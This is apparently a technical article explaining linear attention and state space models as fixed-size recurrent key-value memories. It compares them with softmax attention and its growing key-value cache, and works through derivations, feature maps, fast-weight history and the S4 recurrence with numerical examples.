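# Linear attention and state space models as recurrent key-value memories

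## Attention, recurrence and the cost of remembering

Linear attention and state space models are two families of neural network layers for processing sequences, above all text. Both carry a memory of fixed size from one position in the text to the next. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, instead keeps a record of every position it has processed, so its memory grows with the text. *Understanding the Differences in Foundation Models* (Sieber, Amo Alonso et al., 2024) points out that researchers mostly developed the two families separately. Yet the later members of both work in much the same way. They add up products of vectors in one matrix and use that matrix as a lookup table.

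### Tokens, dot products and outer products

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. MIT's lecture notes chapter *Transformers* (2024) gives the example of "talked", which may become "talk" and "ed". The model's basic task is to predict the next token from the ones before it. In an example from Kim's *Linear Transformers for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, a model given "MIT is located in" might choose "Cambridge". It then appends that token to its input and predicts again.

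Training uses the same task on existing text. The whole text is available from the start, so the model can make a prediction at every position, each based on the true earlier tokens rather than the model's own guesses. The task itself therefore allows a computer to work on all positions at once. This is impossible during generation, because token 501 does not exist until the model has produced it.

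The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors with the same number of entries, $a^T b = \sum_i a_i b_i$, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. It is a similarity score that is quick to compute, large and positive when the vectors point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions.

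The outer product takes two vectors and returns a matrix. From a column vector $k$ with $d_k$ entries and a column vector $v$ with $d_v$ entries it builds $k v^T$, which has $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns and holds $k_i v_j$ in row $i$, column $j$. Suppose one now transposes this matrix and multiplies it by some vector $q$:

$$(k v^T)^T q = v \,(k^T q)$$

The read returns $v$ scaled by the dot product of $k$ and $q$. If $q$ equals $k$ and $k$ has length 1 (its squared entries sum to 1), the dot product is 1, so the read returns $v$ exactly. If $q$ is perpendicular to $k$, the read returns zero.

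The outer product of the key $k = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the value $v = (5, -2)$ has the rows $(3, -1.2)$ and $(4, -1.6)$, and reading it with $k$ returns $(5, -2)$. Adding the outer product of a second pair, $k' = (0.8, -0.6)$ and $v' = (1, 7)$, gives a matrix with the rows $(3.8, 4.4)$ and $(3.4, -5.8)$. Neither row looks like either value, but reading with $k$ still returns $(5, -2)$, and reading with $k'$ returns $(1, 7)$. Both reads are exact because the two keys are at right angles. No third key in the plane can be at right angles to both, so adding a third pair would disturb the others.

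This kind of memory is much older than the transformer. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) identifies it with Kohonen's "correlation matrix memory" of 1972, and *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces outer-product memories to Steinbuch in 1961. Schmidhuber's fast weight programmers of the early 1990s added a network that learns what to write. Its slowly trained weights produce vectors whose outer products change the "fast" weights of a second network while that network runs.

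### Softmax attention and its cache

A transformer instead uses attention to draw on earlier tokens. An attention layer multiplies the vector $x_t$ of each token by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$, with $d_k$ entries each, and a value $v_t$ with $d_v$ entries. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) explains these as three roles of the same token. The query represents the current token when it is compared with earlier ones, the key represents an earlier token in that comparison, and the value is what the earlier token contributes to the result. In the book's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the query of "it" should score high against the key of "chicken", so that information about the chicken is added to the vector for "it".

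Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer on the following formula, here for one position $t$:

$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^T k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^T k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

The output $o_t$ is a weighted average of the values so far. The right-hand formula is the softmax, which turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Its exponential turns a moderate lead in score into a large lead in weight. The condition $i \le t$ is the causal mask, which keeps later tokens out of the prediction. If the entries of the query and key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ brings the variance back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores push the softmax into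 a region where it has almost no gradient for training. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, with $d_k = d_v = 64$.

The formula also determines how much computation attention needs. Each token needs a score against every token up to and including itself, which makes $n(n+1)/2$ scores for a text of $n$ tokens, so doubling the length of the text means about four times the work. Vaswani and colleagues put the number of operations at order $n^2 d$ for an attention layer, where $d$ is the number of entries in a token's vector, and at order $n d^2$ for a recurrent layer. Attention therefore needs fewer operations when $n$ is below $d$, which was normally true of the single sentences in machine translation but is far from true of a context of 100,000 tokens. However, one matrix product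 computes all the scores together, so the number of steps that must run one after another does not depend on $n$, and graphics processors are very good at that kind of work.

In generation the picture changes. To produce $o_t$ the layer needs all the keys and values up to $t$. These never change once the layer has computed them, so software stores them instead of computing them again, and this store is the key-value cache. (The literature sometimes states that each generated token costs a transformer the *square* of the current length. Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, do so, for example. That holds only without a cache; with one, the attention cost per token grows in proportion to the length.)

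Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache as

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{entries per head} \times \text{bytes per entry} \times \text{tokens}$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer and 128 entries per head, needs 327,680 bytes for every token at two bytes per entry. That comes to 42 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens and 328 GB for a million, more than four of Nvidia's H100 processors can hold together, and this is for one user's text.

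The model must read the entire cache for each new token, which is a bigger problem than storing it. Singh counts about one arithmetic operation per byte read in attention, or eight when eight query heads share each key and value. An H100 needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so in long texts they are mostly idle while data is read from memory. Serving many users at once does not help, because they share the model's weights but each has a separate cache.

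One way to shrink the cache is to share keys and values between heads, as Llama-3-70B does. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), the 42 GB would be 336 GB if each of the 64 query heads had its own keys and values. DeepSeek-V2 compresses keys and values into one shorter vector per layer, which reduces the cache to about 69,000 bytes per token. Other methods store each number in fewer bits. All of these reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows with the length of the text. Stopping the growth requires discarding tokens, for instance by keeping only the first few and a sliding window of recent ones, which permanently loses the middle of the text. Such a window is already a crude fixed-size memory, since it keeps some tokens whole and nothing of the rest.

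### Recurrent networks

Fixed-size memories were the normal case before 2017. A classical recurrent neural network keeps a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, and updates it at each token by

$$h_t = g(U h_{t-1} + W x_t)$$

where $U$ and $W$ are learned matrices and $g$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes every entry into the range from −1 to 1. The model predicts the next token from $h_t$ alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of their textbook, describe the hidden state as a summary of the prior context that can in principle reach back to the very first word. The LSTM and the GRU, the forms that dominated in practice, add gates that control how much of the old state survives each step.

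A fixed-size state is close to ideal for generation because the millionth token takes the same time and memory as the tenth. It doesn't change the number of steps, though, because any model that produces one token at a time needs a step for each, however much memory it uses. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two quantities, the serial time of generation and its memory footprint.

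Classical recurrent networks fell behind in training because their states must be computed in order. Computing $h_{1000}$ requires $h_{999}$, which requires $h_{998}$, and so on, so most of a parallel processor sits idle. The dependence of each step on the last does not by itself prevent parallel computation. A running total also depends on the previous total, but ten people can add up a long column of figures quickly if each adds a tenth of it and they combine the subtotals. This works because sums can be regrouped. A thousand nested applications of the update $g$ generally have no shorter equivalent, so the work cannot be divided into subtotals in the same way.

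Removing $g$ from the path between one state and the next makes it possible to regroup the steps again. If each new state is the old one multiplied by a matrix, plus a new term, any run of steps collapses into a single step of the same form, so different processors can handle different runs. The matrix and the added term may depend nonlinearly on the current token, as long as the update stays linear in the state. State space models use updates of this form, beginning with S4, which applies the same matrix at every step. Linear attention obtains the same form by dropping the softmax.

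Complexity theory can estimate how much restricting a recurrence to be linear helps parallel computation. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (Merrill, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares networks by the depth of the circuits that compute them, meaning the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another. The gates in these circuits take a bounded number of inputs, so even the sums inside attention need a depth of order $\log n$ for a text of $n$ tokens, or roughly 16 to 20 for 64,000 to a million tokens. Linear recurrences need about three times the depth of a transformer at those lengths. Nonlinear recurrences probably need a depth of order $\log^2 n$, or 256 to 400, and more still if their numbers may have very many digits. The estimate for nonlinear recurrences assumes that certain complexity classes differ, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

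A nonlinear recurrent network can still be trained in parallel if its hidden states are computed by successive approximation. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) treats all the hidden states of a text as the unknowns of one large system of equations. The method starts with a guess for the whole sequence of states, replaces each nonlinear step with its linear approximation around the guess, solves the resulting linear recurrence in parallel, and repeats from the improved guess. Three rounds were enough for every network they tried. Adapted LSTMs and GRUs with 7 billion parameters, trained this way, predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than computing the states one step at a time.

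This does not contradict Merrill and colleagues, whose result concerns the hardest computations a nonlinear network could perform. For an arbitrary network, the method is guaranteed to converge only within as many rounds as there are tokens, which would save no time. Danieli and colleagues also had to redesign their cells, because the linear approximations involve a matrix per token, and multiplying full matrices takes too much computation. Other designs still process their training texts one token after another, such as M²RNN, a recent network mentioned in *ParaTTT* (2026) that has a nonlinear update of a matrix-shaped memory. The fast method itself works by solving linear recurrences several times over.

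### A state of fixed size

The *state* of a recurrent layer is the set of numbers it carries from one token to the next, which are its only record of earlier tokens. The *prefix state* is the state after the first $t$ tokens, viewed as a summary of them. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this with one function that computes the new state and another that computes the prediction, both from the old state and the current token. If two different prefixes lead to the same state, the same later tokens will therefore produce the same predictions after either one. A transformer also fits this definition, with its cache as the state, but its state grows with each token.

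The table combines comparisons from Vaswani and colleagues and from Yau and colleagues. It shows only how each entry depends on the number of tokens $n$, and it counts a whole matrix product or sum as one step.

| Layer | Work in training | Steps in sequence in training | Memory in generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $n^2$ | constant | $n$ |
| Classical recurrent network | $n$ | $n$ | constant |
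| Linear recurrence | $n$ | $\log n$ | constant |

The notation is as follows. All vectors are columns, and the state is a matrix $S_t$ with $d_k$ rows and $d_v$ columns that starts at zero. In the simplest case each token writes the outer product of its key and its value, and the layer reads with the query:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T, \qquad o_t = S_t^T q_t$$

Later models also shrink or correct the old state before adding to it. Many papers, including the one by Yau and colleagues, write the state as the transpose, a sum of $v_t k_t^T$, which holds the same content. The *state size* is the number of entries in the state, $d_k \times d_v$ for each head.

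No such recurrence reproduces softmax attention exactly. Sieber and colleagues show that softmax attention can be written as a linear recurrence, but only with a state of infinitely many entries. Replacing the cache with a matrix therefore changes what the layer computes. It also changes how much memory the layer needs. With $d_k = d_v = 128$, a head's state has 16,384 entries, while its cache grows by 256 entries with every token and is larger than the state beyond 64 tokens. A model with the layers and key-value heads of Llama-3-70B would need about 21 MB for its state at two bytes per entry, whatever the sequence length. At 128,000 tokens, its cache would be 2,000 times as large. What does a model gain and lose when a fixed-size state replaces the growing cache?

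## Linear attention as a running sum of key-value products

Softmax attention has to cache every key for as long as new queries may arrive, because it cannot compute $\exp(q_t^T k_i / \sqrt{d_k})$ until it has both the query and the key. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential with a score that splits into one factor for the query and one for the key, and the rest of their derivation only regroups sums.

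### The derivation

They start from attention with an arbitrary similarity function:

$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{i \le t} \mathrm{sim}(q_t, k_i)}$$

Choosing $\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \exp(q^T k/\sqrt{d_k})$ gives softmax attention. Other choices are open too, on the single condition that the score is never negative, so that the output remains a weighted average of the values. Linear attention uses

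$$\mathrm{sim}(q,k) = \phi(q)^T \phi(k)$$

where the feature map $\phi$ turns a vector with $d_k$ entries into one with $m$ entries. Each term of the numerator is now a number, $\phi(q_t)^T\phi(k_i)$, times the vector $v_i$. By the outer-product identity $(k v^T)^T q = v\,(k^T q)$, that term equals $(\phi(k_i) v_i^T)^T \phi(q_t)$. The query is the last factor of every term, so it moves outside the sum:

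$$\sum_{i \le t} \left(\phi(q_t)^T\phi(k_i)\right) v_i = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^T\Big)^T \phi(q_t)$$

The same step works for the denominator. The two sums that remain do not involve the query at all. One is the state $S_t$, a matrix with $m$ rows and $d_v$ columns, and the other is a vector $z_t$ with $m$ entries, the normaliser. Each differs from its predecessor by a single term, which gives the recurrence

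$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)\, v_t^T, \qquad z_t = z_{t-1} + \phi(k_t), \qquad o_t = \frac{S_t^T \phi(q_t)}{z_t^T \phi(q_t)}$$

with both starting at zero. Once the layer has added a token's term, it can discard that token's key and value.

The same regrouping is easier to see for a whole text at once. Let $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be matrices whose rows are the queries, keys and values, with $\phi$ already applied to the first two. Without a causal mask the numerators are $(QK^T)V$, which equals $Q(K^TV)$ because matrix multiplication is associative. The left-hand grouping builds a table of $n \times n$ scores, while the right-hand one builds a single small matrix and never compares two tokens directly. With the mask $M$, which holds 1 where a token may see another and 0 elsewhere, the formula becomes

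$$O = \left((QK^T) \odot M\right) V$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*, point out that this multiplication blocks the shortcut, since it sits between the two matrix products. Position $t$ needs a sum over its own first $t$ tokens, so one shared matrix $K^TV$ will not do. The recurrence supplies the $n$ different matrices $S_1, \dots, S_n$ instead. (Computing them in parallel for training takes further work, which a later section covers.)

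The masked, quadratic form and the recurrent form compute the same function. Any approximation comes from the choice of $\phi$, not from the regrouping. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning*, list the conditions for exact equality: the state starts at zero, the denominator is not zero, and the implementation does not add a small constant to the denominator for safety, as implementations often do. Huang (2026), in *Expanding Attention*, compared the two forms numerically on 64 tokens, using a polynomial feature map at six levels of detail, and found that the outputs differed by at most $7.3 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

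By convention, the layer writes a token before it reads, and it stores each value under the key of the same token. Zhang and colleagues instead store $v_t$ under the key of the previous token, because predicting the next token means going from what the model has seen to what comes next. Their models, which also change the update rule, remained competitive in language modelling and did better on addition problems longer than those in training.

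### Two tokens worked through

In the simplest case $\phi$ is the identity, meaning it leaves vectors unchanged, and the layer skips the division by $z_t^T\phi(q_t)$. Take two tokens with $k_1 = (1,0)$, $v_1 = (1,2)$, $k_2 = (0,1)$ and $v_2 = (3,0)$. After both writes the state is

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

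Reading with $k_1$ returns the first row, $(1,2)$, which is $v_1$. Reading with the query $q = (0.6, 0.8)$ returns 0.6 times the first row plus 0.8 times the second, which is $(0.6, 1.2) + (2.4, 0) = (3, 1.2)$. The quadratic form gives the same vector from the stored keys and values. The scores are $q^T k_1 = 0.6$ and $q^T k_2 = 0.8$, so the output is $0.6\,v_1 + 0.8\,v_2 = (3, 1.2)$.

The weights 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4, so this output is not an average. With the normaliser $z_2 = (1,1)$, we divide by $z_2^T q = 1.4$, which shrinks the output to about $(2.14, 0.86)$. Softmax attention with the usual scaling by $\sqrt{2}$ gives weights of 0.46 and 0.54 and a similar output of about $(2.07, 0.93)$.

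Lengthening the query changes the relative weights in the softmax layer but not in the linear one. Multiplying $q$ by 20 changes the softmax weights to 0.06 and 0.94, so the layer returns mostly $v_2$. In the linear layer the proportions stay at 3 to 4. With the normaliser the output doesn't change, and without it the output is 20 times as long but points in the same direction. A softmax layer can therefore single out the best match by making its queries or keys longer, while a linear layer with the identity map cannot. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* concludes more generally that a transformer without the softmax computes nothing that a fixed-size matrix could not, even though its cache grows without limit.

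When keys overlap, their values mix in every read, a problem that later models reduce with the delta rule.

### The size of the state and the cache

The break-even point of 64 tokens between state and cache, for a head with $d_k = d_v = 128$, assumes the identity map. In general the two are equal in size at

$$n = \frac{m\, d_v}{d_k + d_v}$$

tokens. The normaliser adds $m$ more entries, here 128, or less than one percent. For shorter texts the state is the larger of the two, and *A Self-Pruning Transformer* (2026) notes that this is often the case at short lengths when the compared models have similar numbers of parameters.

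The break-even point also depends on how a model shares its keys and values. In Llama-3-70B, eight query heads share each key and value. A linear layer with the same sharing would also share the state, because the state does not depend on the queries, so the break-even point stays at 64 tokens. If all 64 heads of a layer had separate states, those states would hold 1,048,576 entries in total. The shared cache grows by 2,048 entries per token, so it would reach that size after 512 tokens.

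Time per generated token follows the same pattern. Huang measured it on a CPU, with random vectors and a feature map that gave each head a state of 9,945 entries. The linear layer took 7.3 microseconds per token after both 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, while softmax attention with a cache rose from 8.1 to 558 microseconds over the same range. The absolute times would be different on a GPU, but the constant time of the linear layer and the growing time of softmax attention come from the algorithms.

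### Feature maps

Katharopoulos and colleagues used a simple feature map in their experiments that applies $\mathrm{elu}(x) + 1$ to each entry, giving $x + 1$ for positive $x$ and $e^x$ otherwise. All features are positive, so all scores are too. There are as many features as entries, so the map does not enlarge the state. Setting negative entries to zero would also avoid negative scores, but those entries would then have no gradient, so training could not adjust them.

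This map makes no attempt to imitate the exponential. A polynomial map comes closer, because raising scores to a power widens the gap between good and poor matches. For vectors with two entries, the map

$$\phi(x) = (x_1^2,\; \sqrt{2}\,x_1 x_2,\; x_2^2)$$

gives $\phi(q)^T\phi(k) = (q^T k)^2$. In the two-token example the scores 0.6 and 0.8 become 0.36 and 0.64, so the second token's lead over the first grows from a factor of 1.33 to 1.78.

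Squaring the dot product makes the state larger, because the square for vectors with $d_k$ entries needs one feature for each pair of entries, $d_k(d_k+1)/2$ in all. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025) uses such powers in place of the exponential, and reports that for heads of size 64 the square enlarges the state about 32 times, the third power about 700 times and the fourth about 12,000 times. For a head with $d_k = d_v = 128$, squaring means that the key-value cache becomes as large as the state at 4,128 tokens instead of 64. The larger state can hold more and requires no additional parameters, so the increase isn't necessarily a drawback.

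The exponential is an infinite sum of such powers:

$$e^x = 1 + x + \frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^3}{6} + \dots$$

Mongaras and Larson (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention*, use this series to write the numerator of softmax attention as a sum of infinitely many recurrent memories. The memory for power $n$ has $d_k^n \times d_v$ entries and has weight $1/n!$ in the sum. Plain linear attention uses only the memory for $n = 1$.

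No finite number of features can reproduce the exponential exactly for texts of every length. With $m$ features, a table of scores between any set of queries and any set of keys has at most $m$ independent rows. But the table of exponentiated dot products among $N$ distinct vectors has $N$ independent rows, however large $N$ is, so matching it takes at least $N$ features.

One can still cut the series off after a few powers. Huang tested this on random data, with 2,048 tokens, keys of 16 entries and values of 64 entries. Softmax attention took 32.7 milliseconds on the same data, and its cache would hold 163,840 entries.

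| Highest power kept | State entries per head | Relative error against softmax | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.00825 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 9,945 | 0.000647 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 62,985 | 0.0000355 | 138.5 |
| 4 | 314,925 | 0.00000336 | 635.5 |
| 5 | 1,322,685 | 0.000000183 | 2,269.6 |

Each additional power reduces the error by a factor of about 10 to 18 and multiplies the size of the state by 4 to 9. From the fourth power on, the state is larger than the cache it was meant to replace. Huang concludes that stopping at the square is the best compromise.

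These errors are small partly because Huang scaled all queries and keys to length 1 and divided their dot products by 2, which keeps the exponent between −0.5 and 0.5. In that range the largest softmax weight is at most 2.7 times the smallest, so the attention layer being approximated could not single out one token. In a smaller test with unscaled vectors, exponents reached 5.57. The error was 11 percent with powers up to the fourth and rose to 14 percent when the fifth was added. A truncated series can also give negative weights. At $x = -4$ the sum $1 + x$ is −3, whereas $e^{-4}$ is 0.018. Stopping at an even power avoids this.

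Results from trained language models nevertheless give some support to the series view. In *2Mamba2Furious* (2026), Mongaras and Larson found that adding the memories for higher powers brings accuracy closer and closer to that of full softmax attention.

A different approach estimates the exponential by chance. If the entries of a vector $w$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then

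$$\exp(q^T k) = \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(w^T q - \tfrac{1}{2}\|q\|^2\right)\exp\left(w^T k - \tfrac{1}{2}\|k\|^2\right)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all draws. One factor contains only the query and the other only the key, so each draw of $w$ provides one feature. The Performer, which Choromanski and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses random features of this positive kind. The average is exact only with infinitely many draws, and *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* judges that such approximations do not perform well in practice.

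### Why later models dropped the normaliser

Most later models kept $S_t$ but dropped $z_t$. One reason is that $z_t$ is a sum of positive numbers, so it grows with the length of the text. *ReGLA* (2025) notes that this growth can make the layer unstable on long inputs.

Training is a more serious problem. Qin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, calculated how fast an attention weight changes with its score $s$. The rate is at most 1/4 in softmax attention, but in linear attention the bound is $1/(4|s|)$, which grows without limit as the score approaches zero. If two tokens both have a score of 0.001, raising one score by 0.001 moves that token's weight from 1/2 to 2/3 in linear attention, but by 0.00025 in softmax attention. Over 50,000 training steps, the gradients of a model with $\mathrm{elu}+1$ and a normaliser varied more than twice as much, relative to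 their size, as those of a softmax transformer.

Deleting the denominator without adding other normalisation makes the model much worse. Qin and colleagues compared versions by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity was 4.98 with the denominator and 797 without it. When they replaced the denominator with RMSNorm, which divides the output vector by the root mean square of its entries, perplexity was 4.94.

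RMSNorm can replace the denominator $z_t^T\phi(q_t)$ because the denominator is a single positive number, and RMSNorm cancels any positive factor common to all entries of a vector. If a model applies RMSNorm to each head's output, putting the denominator back changes almost nothing. This also explains why *ReGLA* can cite work that dropped the denominator without loss, despite the perplexity of 797. Yang and colleagues, one of the two groups it cites for this, also normalise the output.

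Mongaras and Larson tried the same replacement in softmax attention. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on three collections of text, keeping the exponential but dividing by the length of the output vector instead of the sum of the weights. The training curves precisely matched those of ordinary softmax attention. So the form of the denominator seems to matter little even when the weights come from an exponential, as long as something keeps the output bounded. The choice can still determine whether a model trains at all. In *SeedFold* (2025), a model that predicts the structures of biological molecules, linear attention converged only with a different feature function and output normalisation in place of the denominator.

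Removing the denominator removes the risk of dividing by zero, so the features no longer have to be positive, as Liu and Zhou (2026) point out in *Ghost in the Kernel*. The model can then use even the identity map, which Yang and colleagues report works well in practice. This leaves a recurrence with the write $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^T$ and the read $o_t = S_t^T q_t$. Zhang and colleagues note that models of this form often control the size of the state directly, by shrinking the old state or scaling each write.

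### Fast weights and Hopfield networks

*Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) proposed this recurrence almost thirty years before linear attention, as an alternative to ordinary recurrent networks. In a recurrent network with 100 hidden units, training sets about 10,000 weights between them, but only 100 numbers change while the network runs. Schmidhuber wanted a higher ratio of changing numbers to trained weights, and outer products provide one because two vectors of 100 entries are enough to change 10,000 fast weights. In today's terms, the slow network consists of the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values, and the fast weights are $S_t$.

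Hinton and Plaut had already given each connection a slow and a fast weight in 1987. Both weights followed the same training procedure at different learning rates, so no network learned what to write to the fast weights.

*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* established the formal equivalence with linear attention in 2021. If one removes the softmax from a transformer, its input-output behaviour is exactly that of the fast weight model from the early 1990s. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* therefore calls the old model an "unnormalized linear transformer". It also finds the derivation itself in earlier work. In 2016 Ba and colleagues connected a fast weight network to a form of attention, with one hidden state serving as both key and value. Aizerman and colleagues had used the same algebra in 1964 for the perceptron, a simple classifier. Its weight vector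 is a sum of training examples $x_i$ multiplied by labels $y_i$, and its score for a new input $x$ can be computed in two ways:

$$\Big(\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)^T x = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i^T x)$$

The left side uses a fixed-size memory, while the right side uses a list of all examples. Replacing the labels with value vectors gives linear attention.

Hopfield networks, named after a 1982 paper, also store patterns by adding up outer products. Each pattern $x$ has entries of 1 and −1 and contributes $x x^T$, so it is its own key and value. For example, suppose a network stores only the pattern $(1, 1, -1, -1)$ and receives the damaged version $(1, 1, -1, 1)$. Their dot product is 2, so multiplying the stored matrix by the damaged version gives $(2, 2, -2, -2)$, and keeping only the signs restores the original. Linear attention writes and reads in the same way, except that the value differs from the key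 and the layer reads only once. It also has no step like taking signs, so contributions from other patterns stay in the output. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* refers to work by Ramsauer and colleagues that interprets softmax attention as one step of a newer Hopfield-type network.

### The results of 2020

Katharopoulos and colleagues tested their model mainly on images and speech. In a preliminary test, small models copied sequences of up to 128 symbols, and linear attention reached the same loss as softmax attention. They then trained models to generate images one pixel at a time and scored the models by the number of bits needed per pixel value, where lower is better. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the linear model scored 0.644 bits against 0.621 for softmax, but it generated images 317 times as fast (142.8 per second against 0.45). On CIFAR-10,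 a set of small colour photographs, it generated images 4,462 times as fast and scored slightly better, at 3.40 bits against 3.47. Both CIFAR-10 models had trained for one week on one graphics processor, and the linear model completed three times as many passes over the data in that time.

The speed factors overstate the advantage of a fixed-size state, because the softmax model in these comparisons did not cache its keys and values and recomputed them for every pixel. Some of the gain comes from lower memory use rather than from faster steps, since the linear model's small state allowed a single processor to generate 10,000 MNIST images at once.

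The results for speech recognition were more mixed. On 80 hours of newspaper text read aloud, the linear model got 8.08 percent of the speech sounds wrong, compared with 5.12 percent for softmax and 10.94 percent for an LSTM. But it trained more than three times as fast per pass as the softmax model.

Yang and colleagues write that linear attention generally underperforms softmax attention in language modelling, often by a significant margin. One possible cause, which Qin and colleagues found, is that linear attention often spreads its weight over the whole text, even in early layers, while softmax attention concentrates on nearby tokens. The recurrence does not favour recent tokens, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Unless the keys carry information about position, a pair written a thousand tokens ago counts as much in $S_t$ as one written just now.

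## S4: a linear recurrence that stores the past by its age

The plain sum in linear attention does not depend on when a token arrived, whereas S4 (Structured State Space sequence model) weights each earlier input only by how many steps ago it arrived. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021) introduced S4 in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* and tested it on sequences of up to 16,384 steps.

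### From a continuous system to a recurrence

S4 starts from a pair of equations that control engineers use to describe physical systems:

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

The input $x(t)$ is one number at each time $t$, the state $h(t)$ is a vector with $N$ entries, and $y(t)$ is the output. $A$ is an $N \times N$ matrix, $B$ is a column vector, and $C$ is a row vector. With $N = 1$, $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, the first equation describes a leaking tank. The input fills the tank, which drains at a rate proportional to its level, so a fraction $e^{-\tau}$ of any input remains after a time $\tau$.

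Real data come in steps, so S4 treats them as samples of a continuous signal, taken at intervals of length $\Delta$. The bilinear method replaces the rate of change by the change over one step, and the state by the average of its old and new values:

$$\frac{h_t - h_{t-1}}{\Delta} = A\,\frac{h_t + h_{t-1}}{2} + B\,x_t$$

Solving for $h_t$ gives a linear recurrence:

$$h_t = \bar A h_{t-1} + \bar B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t$$

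$$\bar A = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} A\right)^{-1}\left(I + \tfrac{\Delta}{2} A\right), \qquad \bar B = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2} A\right)^{-1} \Delta B$$

For the leaking tank with $\Delta = 0.1$, $\bar A$ is $0.95/1.05$, or about 0.905, which is very close to the exact value, $e^{-0.1}$. Some later models instead use $\bar A = e^{\Delta A}$, which assumes the input stays constant during each step. The choice makes no noticeable difference to accuracy.

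Because S4 starts from a continuous-time system, a trained model can adapt to a new sampling rate. Gu, Goel and Ré trained S4 to recognise ten spoken words from raw audio, with 98.3 percent accuracy. For recordings with half as many samples per second, they only had to change $\Delta$, and the model reached 96.3 percent without retraining.

### The same layer as a convolution

If the state starts at zero, substituting the recurrence into itself gives

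$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} C \bar A^{\,t-s} \bar B\, x_s$$

If the state has a single entry, with $\bar A = 0.9$ and $\bar B = C = 1$, the inputs 1, 0, 0, 2 produce the states 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 2.729. In the final state, the first input is weighted by $0.9^3 = 0.729$ and the last by 1.

The number $K_j = C\bar A^{\,j}\bar B$ is the weight of an input that is $j$ steps old. Since $\bar A$ is the same at every step, every position uses the same list of weights, called the kernel, and $y_t = \sum_j K_j x_{t-j}$. In the example the kernel begins 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729. This sum is a convolution, and the fast Fourier transform computes it efficiently by transforming the kernel and the input, multiplying the results entry by entry, and transforming back. For a sequence of $L$ steps this takes on the order of $L \log L$ operations. At 16,384 steps, computing the sum directly would take 134 million multiplications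 per channel.

During training, when the whole sequence is available, S4 therefore produces all outputs at once without computing any state. During generation, it uses the recurrence. Gu, Goel and Ré measured 48,000 generated tokens per second, compared with 800 for a transformer of similar size. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) caution in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* that this is the combined output of a large batch, not the speed a single user would see.

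The convolution works only if the transition is the same at every token, so models whose transition varies, such as Mamba, compute their states with a parallel scan instead.

### HiPPO: the state as a summary of the past signal

In the scalar example, the state 2.729 could also have come from a single input of 2.729 at the last step. A state with more entries can resolve such ambiguities, but only with a suitable $A$. On handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, a predecessor of S4 reached 60 percent accuracy with a random $A$ and 98 percent with one from the theory in *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020).

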